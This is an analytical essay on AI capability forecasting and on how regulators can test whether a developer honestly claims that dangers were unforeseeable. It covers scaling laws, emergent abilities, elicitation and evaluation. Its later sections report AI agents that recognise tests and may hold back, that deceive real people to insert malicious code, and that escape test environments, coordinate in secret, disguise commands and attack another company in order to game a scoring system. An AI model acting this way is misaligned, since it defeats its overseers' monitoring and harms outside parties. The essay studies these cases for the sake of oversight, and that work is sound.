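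Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, and their avoidable losses are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 0.8, so α is 1 and β is about 0.097. For a planned model with 10,000 units, the formula gives an avoidable loss of 10,000^(−0.097), or about 0.41. The developer can calculate this before paying for a training run a hundred times bigger than any it has done.

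The forecast is of very little use for predicting what the model will be able to do. If the unavoidable loss is 1.7, the total loss falls from 2.34 to 2.11 between the third model and the planned one, so the probability the model typically gives to the right word rises from about 10% to 12%. Nobody could tell from this whether the model had learned to break into a network. Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ substantially on particular tasks, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out.

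### How steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a break-in right, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves its chance of failing at any one step.

| Units of computing power | Chance of failing at each step | Break-ins completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

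The middle column improves at a constant rate, but the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who gave the second model 50 such tasks would more likely than not see no successes, and could honestly report that it had no ability to break into networks. They would have seen that ability coming if they had recorded how many steps the model got right.

Researchers have argued for several years about whether real jumps are like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the dispute to 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then do much better. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the tests. They argued that marking answers only right or wrong produces a jump, even though the probability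 the model assigns to the right answer improves smoothly.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of exam questions, using the probability of the right answer and another measure that gives partial credit. Scores still rose sharply only when the loss fell below a threshold. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), doubt that the abilities are new and attribute them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, whether a tester sees an ability depends partly on how she words the prompt.

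The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. Both measures matter to an overseer. A break-in that fails at the nineteenth step may do little harm, so the company under attack faces a sudden jump in danger when a model can finish the break-in. But a smooth measure may have given the developer warning, and the overseer can ask whether anyone looked at such a measure. Du and colleagues' result limits how much she can expect from smooth measures, since nobody knows where a threshold lies until some model has crossed it.

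### How accurate forecasts of test scores are

Since 2025 researchers have put numbers on how well they can forecast particular tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula works for many popular tests:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. A and α are constants for each test (this α is not the one in the loss formula). The formula implies that each tenfold increase in computing power divides −log Q by the same number.

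It works fairly well on the imaginary break-ins. The second and third models completed 1.2% and 12.2% of them, so their values of −log Q, using natural logarithms, are 4.46 and 2.11. The tenfold increase therefore divided the value by about 2.1. Dividing by 2.1 again gives 1.00, which corresponds to a success rate of 37%, compared with 36% in the table.

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion weights. They fitted the formula to the smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 tests, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. However, they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. That rule would have excluded the 1.2% result in the break-in example, so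 they would have had no forecast until the jump had already begun.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify. Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's models but improved smoothly in another's, even though both groups used some of the same training text.

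The two results are less contradictory than they look. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model by the same method and chose 12 well-known tests, while Lourie and colleagues used the tasks from the earlier study and compared models trained on different texts. Lourie and colleagues also counted a sudden jump as irregular even if a more flexible formula could have fitted it. A developer planning its next model is usually in the same position as Krajewski and colleagues, because it controls the method and can train as many small models as it can afford. An overseer should therefore expect the developer to forecast better than outsiders can, unless it has changed its method, which would make its old small models a poor guide.

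Lourie, Hu and Cho later built a better forecasting tool with two colleagues (Hu et al.). It uses the first 20% of a training run to predict scores for the rest. Over 66 tasks, its error averaged 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the standard method. It also gave a range for each forecast that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time.

Many of these scores hardly varied, so an error of two points may not show much skill. A skill score of the kind used on Exxon's temperature forecasts corrects for this by comparing the tool's error with that of a baseline, which here predicts that a model will match the average score of earlier models on the same task. On a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the tool's error was 0.5 points against 6.6 for the baseline, a skill of 92%. The skill was 48% on exam questions and only 25% on a set of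 yes-or-no questions. The models had at most 12 billion weights, which is small by the standards of the leading developers, so these figures may not hold for the largest models.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions or to reason, and this "post-training" can change its scores a great deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score to expect after post-training, given the computing power used in the original training. They drew a line meant to lie above 98% of models, then checked it against models released later. On four of six tests, the share below the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard maths problems, later models kept scoring above the line because developers had found better ways to train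 models to reason. Forecasts based on computing power can miss such improvements, which may matter most for skills that developers are working hard to improve.

### Forecasts of the most advanced models

The studies above mostly predict the performance of small models from that of smaller ones. Two forecasts made around the start of 2025 predicted how the best models in the world would perform a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended trends in users' ratings of successive models and converted the ratings into test scores.

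| Test | Best score when the survey began | Survey's median forecast | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | None | 73% |
| Very hard maths (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | None | 41% |

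These are respectable forecasts for a year of rapid change. On the hacking test, a forecast of no progress would have been wrong by 47 points, so the survey's error of 20 points gives it a skill of 57%, and Pimpale and colleagues' error of 16 points gives theirs 66%. But both forecasts were slightly too high on ordinary programming and much too low on hacking, the more dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests that some people in the survey ignored the existing trend, and that others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more computing power on each answer.

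The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has also underestimated progress in hacking. It measures the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February 2026 it changed the figure to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded that projection too.

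A developer can fairly cite these misses as evidence that hacking ability is hard to forecast precisely. They give only weak support to the claim that nobody could see it coming, because all three forecasters expected large gains but underestimated their size. An overseer could reasonably ask for higher forecasts of hacking ability, though three misses in about a year and a half do not guarantee that the next forecast will also be too low.

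Forecasts of real-world effects have done worse. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading developers was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from "medium" to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and it did. One outcome can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but Epoch AI also mentions a separate study in which expert forecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much models would help people with biological work.

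### Why a finished model can still surprise its developer

Once a model exists, the developer can test for a skill instead of forecasting it. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model's best performance. Pimpale and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on fixing software faults, using a simple "scaffold", the software that lets a model run commands, edit files and try again. The model scored about 33%. With someone else's scaffold, it scored 62%. If a developer had run only the simple test and announced that the model could fix a third of the faults, that figure would have reflected the choice of scaffold as much as the model's ability.

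*Frontier Lag* (2026) makes this point about research papers in general, and reports that the evaluation group METR found that results on some tasks differed more between testing methods than between versions of a model. Elicitation also includes how much computing power testers allow, usually counted in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens for a model to solve, and some required up to 50 million. When it studies trends, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage.

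More computing power does not always improve a model's test results. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that it helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether an attack succeeds. On a set of medical tasks, models reached their best scores within the normal computing budget. If a model fails a hacking test and a medical test on the same small budget, an overseer should therefore trust the hacking result less.

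Weak elicitation is partly the developer's responsibility, since the developer can buy more tokens and hire better testers. But it can't test a model with tools that nobody has built yet, such as a scaffold that someone outside the company writes six months after release and that nearly doubles the model's score. It can still expect such improvements, because they have happened before, and say that the model's scores will probably rise by an amount it can't predict.

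### Models that recognise tests

A newer source of doubt is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) is based on tests that AISI ran before models were released. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's finding that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

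A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure, and even if it suspects a test, it may behave as it would anyway. The figure also matters more for judging a model's behaviour than its skill. A model that breaks into a practice network when asked has shown that it can, whatever it suspects. Recognising a test hides a skill only if the model deliberately holds back. But a model that avoids causing harm in a test may do so because it has noticed the test, in which case its good behaviour is little evidence of how it will act when nobody is checking.

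Suppose that one model in five would misbehave in ordinary use, and that well-behaved models pass a behaviour test 99% of the time. If the badly behaved models don't recognise the test, perhaps 40% of them pass, and a pass cuts the chance that a model is badly behaved from 20% to 9%. If they do recognise it and 95% of them pass, a pass cuts the chance only to 19%, so the developer learns almost nothing. A failure in the second case still raises the chance from 20% to 56%.

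A test that AISI ran in July 2026 showed how hard such results are to interpret. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in replays that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the test is a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*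 (2026). Both had access to detailed results, so this looks like genuine uncertainty.

The 96% figure does not show a trend by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for an earlier model, but that came from Anthropic's own testing, and the two tests may differ in many ways. Counts like these may also miss cases, because testers usually rely on the reasoning a model writes down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. A model that can do this might also suspect a test without writing that down.

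In May 2026, AISI's researchers warned that this kind of oversight would probably erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties it depends on were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. Like the forecasters of hacking ability, they had predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the speed.

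### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Suppose a developer tells a regulator:

> Nobody can know in advance how good our next model will be at hacking.

No result could ever contradict this. The regulator could ask the developer to replace it with something like the following:

> As of 1 March, before training, we think there is an 80% chance that the model will complete between 35% and 75% of an outside tester's 200 network break-in tasks. This assumes one attempt at each task, up to 50 million tokens, and our best scaffold. Our last three models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the one before, completed 6%, 14% and 27%. We will train the new model with a hundred times as much computing power as the most recent of them. We have no forecast for attacks on power stations, because none of our models has completed one in testing.

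The second version still leaves a good deal of uncertainty, but the regulator can check it. Krajewski and colleagues' formula converts the three earlier scores to 2.81, 1.97 and 1.31. Each tenfold increase therefore cut the value by about a third. Two more cuts of that size give 0.58, which corresponds to a success rate of 56%, close to the middle of the developer's range.

She can also check whether the range is reasonable. When Pimpale and colleagues tried their method on past models, its typical error was 9.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range with an 80% chance of containing the result would extend about 12 points either way. The developer's range extends 20 points either way, which is defensible given how poorly people have forecast AI hacking ability. If the developer had said "between 0% and 100%", she could have asked why it knew so much less than outsiders with public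 data. One result outside the range would prove little, but if the developer makes ten such forecasts, about eight of the results should fall within their ranges.

The number of attempts needs stating because it can change the answer. A model with a 30% chance of success at each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* left out a score of 71.7% on the software test because it came from the best of five attempts, and a real programmer usually has no answer key to show which attempt worked. For hacking, counting the best of several attempts may be better, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked and try again. The regulator might therefore want the developer to forecast success rates for both one attempt and several.

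The last sentence of the rewritten claim is also useful because it separates the skill the developer can forecast from the one it can't, and gives a reason for the difference that someone could check against the developer's test records.

### Which versions of the claim are true

Before training, nobody can usually tell when a skill will appear if every earlier model fails at it completely, even on measures that give partial credit. Nobody can usually predict a model's effects in the world with much precision, or the tools that strangers will build for it. A developer can honestly say these things about every new model, but it should not claim that it expected no surprises. Lourie and colleagues found irregular patterns on 28 of 46 tasks, so a developer that tests many skills should expect some to surprise it, even though it can't say which.

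Developers are usually wrong if they claim that nobody can predict the average error of a larger model trained by the same method. They are also usually wrong if they claim that nobody can estimate, to within several points, its score on a test that smaller models already partly pass. After training, they cannot truthfully claim that a skill is unknowable if they have already seen the model use it, even if they don't know how often people will use that skill to do harm.

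Most of the difficult cases involve a finished model that has failed a test for a dangerous skill. Suppose two developers each report that their model completed none of 200 break-in tasks, and that they don't know whether it ever could. The first developer allowed a million tokens per task, used a basic scaffold and recorded only complete successes. The second allowed 100 million, paid outside specialists to improve the scaffold, counted the steps the model got right, and checked its reasoning for signs that it was holding back. Both may be sincere, but most of the first developer's uncertainty is what Wagner calls preventable, and a regulator could remove much of it by ordering a better test.

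## Comparing a developer's claim with its own forecasts and conduct

A developer that wrongly claims nobody could have known about a skill may still be honest. To distinguish an honest mistake from a dishonest claim, an overseer can compare the claim with what the developer predicted, told other people, funded and tested. Supran and colleagues did part of this for Exxon when they compared its private temperature graphs with its public statements. Five checks extend the method to AI developers. An honest developer can fail any one of them, so the overseer has to consider innocent explanations for each failure.

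Suppose a developer tells a regulator that nobody can know whether its next model will be able to break into a company's network.

### Internal forecasts against public ones

The regulator can look through planning papers, emails and requests for computing power to find predictions that staff wrote down before anyone had tested the model. The regulator should compare these predictions with what the company told outsiders on the same question at the same time.

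Suppose she finds ten such pairs. In each, the company publicly gave a new skill a 50% chance of appearing in its next model, while an internal team gave it 90%. Nine of the ten skills appeared. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the skill appeared and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

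public score = 0.5² = 0.25

internal score = [9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 1 × (0 − 0.9)²] ÷ 10 = (0.09 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the capability appears, so the public figures gave no information about which capabilities were more likely to appear. Against that baseline, the internal forecasts had a skill score of 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 64%. Luck is a poor explanation for this, because if each capability had an even chance of appearing, independently of the others, nine or more would have appeared only about 1% of the time.

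The scores show that the internal team had useful knowledge, but not that whoever gave the public figures had seen the team's forecasts. The team may also have made its forecasts months later, after testing a partly trained model, or may have predicted something easier, such as success on a practice network. Or it may have been one of six teams, and the others said 40%. A public figure of about 50% would then be a fair average, and the regulator would have picked out the team that happened to be right. She needs every internal forecast on the question, including the inaccurate ones.

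Outsiders rarely see what a developer's staff expect, but a staff survey could give them some idea. Suppose a developer polled its employees, and 80% of those who replied expected AI to be able to break into a well-defended company network within three years. If an executive then told a regulator that nobody at the company had any idea whether AI would soon be good at hacking, the regulator could reasonably ask about the survey result.

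She could not take the argument much further, because the 80% is a share of people, and an employee who thinks such break-ins slightly more likely than not may count the same as one who is certain. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the staff who didn't respond may be less convinced. Nor was the question about any particular model. The regulator would learn more by surveying staff anonymously on how likely the next model is to pass a named hacking test.

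### What investors and regulators hear

A developer raising money wants its next model to sound capable and on schedule, but it may prefer to tell a regulator that the model is unpredictable. If it has shown investors a plan for the model to take over the work of junior security testers by spring, it can't easily claim to have no idea how good the model will be at hacking, because finding flaws to fix them takes much the same skill as finding them to exploit them.

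The two accounts may differ for innocent reasons. A sales plan may be a target that the company thinks it could miss. Investors also tend to ask what a model will do in ordinary use, while regulators ask about the worst thing it might do. Lawyers often advise companies to list every conceivable risk when they sell securities, so a warning in a prospectus may not reflect what anyone at the company believes. At ExxonMobil's New York trial, the judge found that the company used its two figures for the cost of carbon, which had looked contradictory, for different purposes. The regulator should therefore ask the developer to explain the difference before drawing a conclusion from it.

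The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opened the state's suit against OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but later admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times.

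This looks bad, but OpenAI made the admission after the attack on Hugging Face, and its earlier assurances were dishonest only if someone responsible for them already knew enough to doubt them. "Lost control" could also cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a serious attack. Outsiders cannot yet tell when the incidents happened or how serious they were because, according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

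### Spending, hiring and security

A developer's spending can show what it expects. If it has hired a team to defend against its model's hacking, bought extra security to stop anyone stealing the model, and reserved computing power for customers who want to use the model to test their networks, somebody there thinks the model will probably be good at hacking.

A company can pay for a precaution without expecting to need it, as people do when they buy fire insurance. The spending shows that the company puts the risk above some minimum, but it doesn't reveal much more. Suppose safeguards cost $5 million and would save the company $50 million if the model turned out to be dangerous. Buying them makes sense if the company thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. A company that bought them could sincerely say that it didn't know whether the chance was 15% or 80%, but not that the danger was negligible.

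Security design can provide the same kind of evidence. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it built its test environment to control risks including unauthorized connections to outside networks. Its engineers weighed this risk against convenience, because some tests needed web pages or software packages. They therefore foresaw that something inside the environment might reach the internet without permission, though they may have thought their controls would prevent it.

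The check also works on a developer that exaggerates danger. A developer that warns the public that its model could cause a catastrophe, but leaves the model where any employee could copy it, may not believe its own warning.

### The same standard of proof for good and bad results

Suppose the developer's model fails one quick hacking test, and the company announces that the model can't hack. When the model passes a later one, the company wants three repetitions and an outside review before it will say anything. Each decision may sound like good science, but together they mean the company requires much less evidence to call the model safe than to call it dangerous.

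This can mislead people even if nobody misreports a result. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the developer runs the test once, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. If the developer repeats the test after each alarming result, up to three runs in all, and accepts the first reassuring result, a dangerous model passes 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³, if the runs are independent). The regulator should ask how many times the developer ran each test and why it repeated any of them.

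Alarming results are worth rechecking because they are sometimes wrong. The scoring software may have a fault, or the model may have found the answer online instead of working it out. This rechecking needs no explanation if the developer checks unexpectedly good results just as carefully.

Unequal standards of evidence are sometimes justified. Rudner argued that we need stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be more serious. By the same reasoning, a developer can reasonably add safeguards on weak evidence and ask for strong evidence before removing them. Unequal standards should count against it only when they favour the conclusion that lets it carry on as before.

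### Cheap tests that nobody ran

The remaining check looks for strategic ignorance. The regulator lists the tests that would have answered her question and finds out what each would have cost, whether anyone proposed it and why the company didn't run it. She can leave out any test whose result would not have changed a decision. The most damaging finding for the developer would be that an employee proposed a cheap test and a manager rejected it for reasons unrelated to cost or science.

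Once a developer has tested whether a model can carry out a break-in, counting the steps it completed takes almost no extra work, so a company that kept only the pass rate should explain why. Other tests are much harder to run, such as "wet lab uplift studies", which examine whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. In these studies, beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's investment in such studies. These studies need volunteers and a laboratory, so it would be unfair to infer much from one that was unfinished when a model came out.

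Some tests are too dangerous to run. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can reliably predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. A developer isn't to blame for not testing whether its model could attack a working power station, but for the same reason it can't demand that test before accepting that the danger is real.

A test is often missing because of an ordinary oversight. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or the one person who knew how to run it was busy with another model. The regulator should then order the test and be suspicious only if the company resists.

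### Three warnings from 2025

Public evidence from 2025 shows that developers did quite well on some of these checks. Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards, and that year three of them used such reports to warn about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published in February 2025, described the company's models as "on the cusp" of its threshold for biological risk. Google reported that one of its models had set off an early-warning alert, which goes off before a model reaches the level Google considers dangerous.

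Anthropic acted on its forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, but it had improved somewhat on related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next leading model stronger protections against misuse and theft, even if it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, with those protections in May 2025.

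OpenAI took longer. In April 2025, it judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "High" threshold for biological capability (OpenAI, *o3 and o4-mini System Card*). By June, it expected its upcoming models to reach that threshold (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). In July, it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. OpenAI said this was a precaution, because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). It gave the same reason when it released GPT-5 in August (OpenAI, *GPT-5*).

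These warnings contradict the blanket claim that developers can't predict capabilities, at least for forecasts a few months ahead. They also compare well with the forecasts of the people Epoch AI surveyed, who gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating to High.

The warnings are harder to score than Exxon's graphs, though. "Substantial probability" is not a number, "on the cusp" has no date, and an alert is compatible with almost anything that follows. Anthropic and OpenAI also decided when to apply the safeguards, so they could make their own forecasts come true. Claude Opus 4's stronger protections don't show that it needed them. A regulator would have learned more from a forecast that the next model had a 60% chance of passing a particular test run by an outside laboratory.

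A developer's precautions are better evidence of its sincerity than its forecasts are. "We cannot rule it out" is true of nearly everything, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Cigarette makers in effect said that they could not rule out other causes of lung cancer, which helped them sell cigarettes. A developer that says it can't rule out a danger and then pays for safeguards, delays a release or turns away some legitimate customers is giving up money to act on its doubt.

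Two companies could both say "we cannot rule it out" about a danger, yet make different decisions about the safeguards that cost $5 million and would save $50 million if the danger occurred. A company that privately puts the probability at 2% expects the safeguards to save only $1 million, so it wouldn't buy them. A company that puts it at 30% expects them to save $15 million, so it would.

Now suppose that looking responsible attracts customers worth $4.5 million. The safeguards then cost the company a net $500,000, and even the company that puts the danger at 2% would buy them. Kayser-Bril and other critics think that warnings about catastrophe do benefit AI developers, so an overseer should subtract any such gain from the cost of a developer's caution before treating what remains as a sign of sincerity. OpenAI and Anthropic probably gained some goodwill in 2025, but they also accepted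 restrictions that their own tests had not yet shown to be necessary, which is roughly the opposite of what the Tobacco Institute did with the Japanese study.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case and is still in dispute. The California Attorney General says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended result of models trying to solve hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* refers more generally to outcomes that "developers may not have anticipated".

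Both sides could be partly right, because they describe the event at different levels of detail. "An agent slipped out of its test environment" is a much broader description than "hundreds of agents worked together to attack another company." CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as calling the attack the first known case of its kind.

OpenAI had already seen the simpler failure. In May 2026, agents in its research environment began leaving notes for one another and found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, and the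 next day agents began to find other ways out.

So by July 7 OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would try to escape again, but also some reason to think it had fixed the problem. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, since its training sometimes rewarded models that solved tasks by unintended methods.

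Who knew about the warnings is less clear. According to OpenAI, some staff saw agents sending one another messages in May and June, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize in early July that this was happening or why it mattered. As in the tobacco appeal, employees' combined knowledge would not show that any one person intended to deceive.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) establishes much of what the agents did. The three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that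 they could cheat on it. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running, so even the records of the incident should be read with some care.

These findings don't settle whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period OpenAI chose, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, though the investigators said they had disclosed any important removals, and they took no payment.

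Some evidence suggests that the surprise was honest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got badly wrong, including the scale of the attack and how willing agents were to sacrifice their own results for the group. If someone who works on these risks was so surprised, OpenAI's staff may have been too. But Cotra came to the case from outside and had not spent May and June watching the agents.

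Other evidence suggests that people anticipated the general danger. In May 2026 METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had contributed a model and non-public information to the report. This evidence also weakens OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit, quoted in The Straits Times, that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, because if the labs had identified it by May, it does not excuse being surprised in July.

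The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time, and the company added no new security measures. Executives at large companies receive many warnings, and a complaint about monitoring is not a forecast that agents will attack another company. But the warning would still matter a great deal if the same executives later approved public assurances about monitoring.

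OpenAI admits in its technical report that the safeguards it already used on released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It had a good reason to turn safeguards off during the tests, which was to measure everything the models could do. But a monitor that alerts staff without blocking anything should not reduce a model's score. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and six days after the attack ended.

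OpenAI and the California Attorney General even seem to disagree about whether OpenAI or Hugging Face alerted the other. OpenAI says it investigated the activity, concluded on July 20 that it was probably connected to the break-in, and informed Hugging Face. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Dated messages between the companies would probably resolve this.

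The public evidence supports a charge of carelessness much better than one of deceit. OpenAI had seen agents escape, but it carried on testing and didn't watch them closely enough. Nobody has yet shown that the company predicted internally that agents would attack an outside company while publicly saying they would not. Evidence of such a forecast would most likely be in the executives' emails.

### Adding up the evidence

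An overseer who has run all five checks will usually have mixed results. One way to combine them is to start with the odds that the developer is being dishonest and multiply those odds by an "evidence ratio" for each finding. The ratio is the probability of that finding if the developer is dishonest, divided by its probability if the developer is honest.

Suppose the overseer initially thinks that one in five developers making this claim exaggerate their doubt, which gives odds of 1 to 4. She then finds an internal forecast that contradicts the public one, and judges this five times as likely if the developer is exaggerating as if it is not. She also finds that the developer told investors something different (twice as likely) and skipped a cheap test (one and a half times as likely).

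odds = (1 ÷ 4) × 5 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.75

probability = 3.75 ÷ (1 + 3.75) = 79%

The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often honest and dishonest AI developers do these things. The starting odds matter just as much. An overseer who began by suspecting one developer in 20 would end at 44% with the same evidence.

Multiplying also assumes that the findings are separate pieces of evidence, and they often overlap. If the developer copied its investor presentation from the internal forecast, the two documents should count as one piece of evidence. Removing the ratio of 2 then lowers the probability from 79% to 65%. If the team also skipped the test because the forecast had already convinced it, the skipped test may add no evidence either, and the probability falls to 56%. The overseer's original 79% would have passed the 75% mark for a fraud accusation in the sealant example, but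 only because she had counted the same evidence more than once.

Findings in the developer's favour belong in the calculation too, with ratios below 1. If she thinks a dishonest developer would be 40% as likely as an honest one to pay for safeguards before anyone required them, evidence of such spending would lower the probability from 79% to 60%.

A contradictory document is also weaker evidence when it comes from a larger search. Suppose one internal document in a thousand appears to contradict the company's public position for a harmless reason, such as a joke, a misunderstanding or an employee's mistake. Someone who reads 5,000 documents from an honest company would then find at least one such document about 99% of the time, so finding one would hardly distinguish it from a dishonest company. The overseer can guard against this by deciding beforehand which forecasts to compare, and by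 counting matches as well as mismatches.

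## Obtaining the records before harm is done

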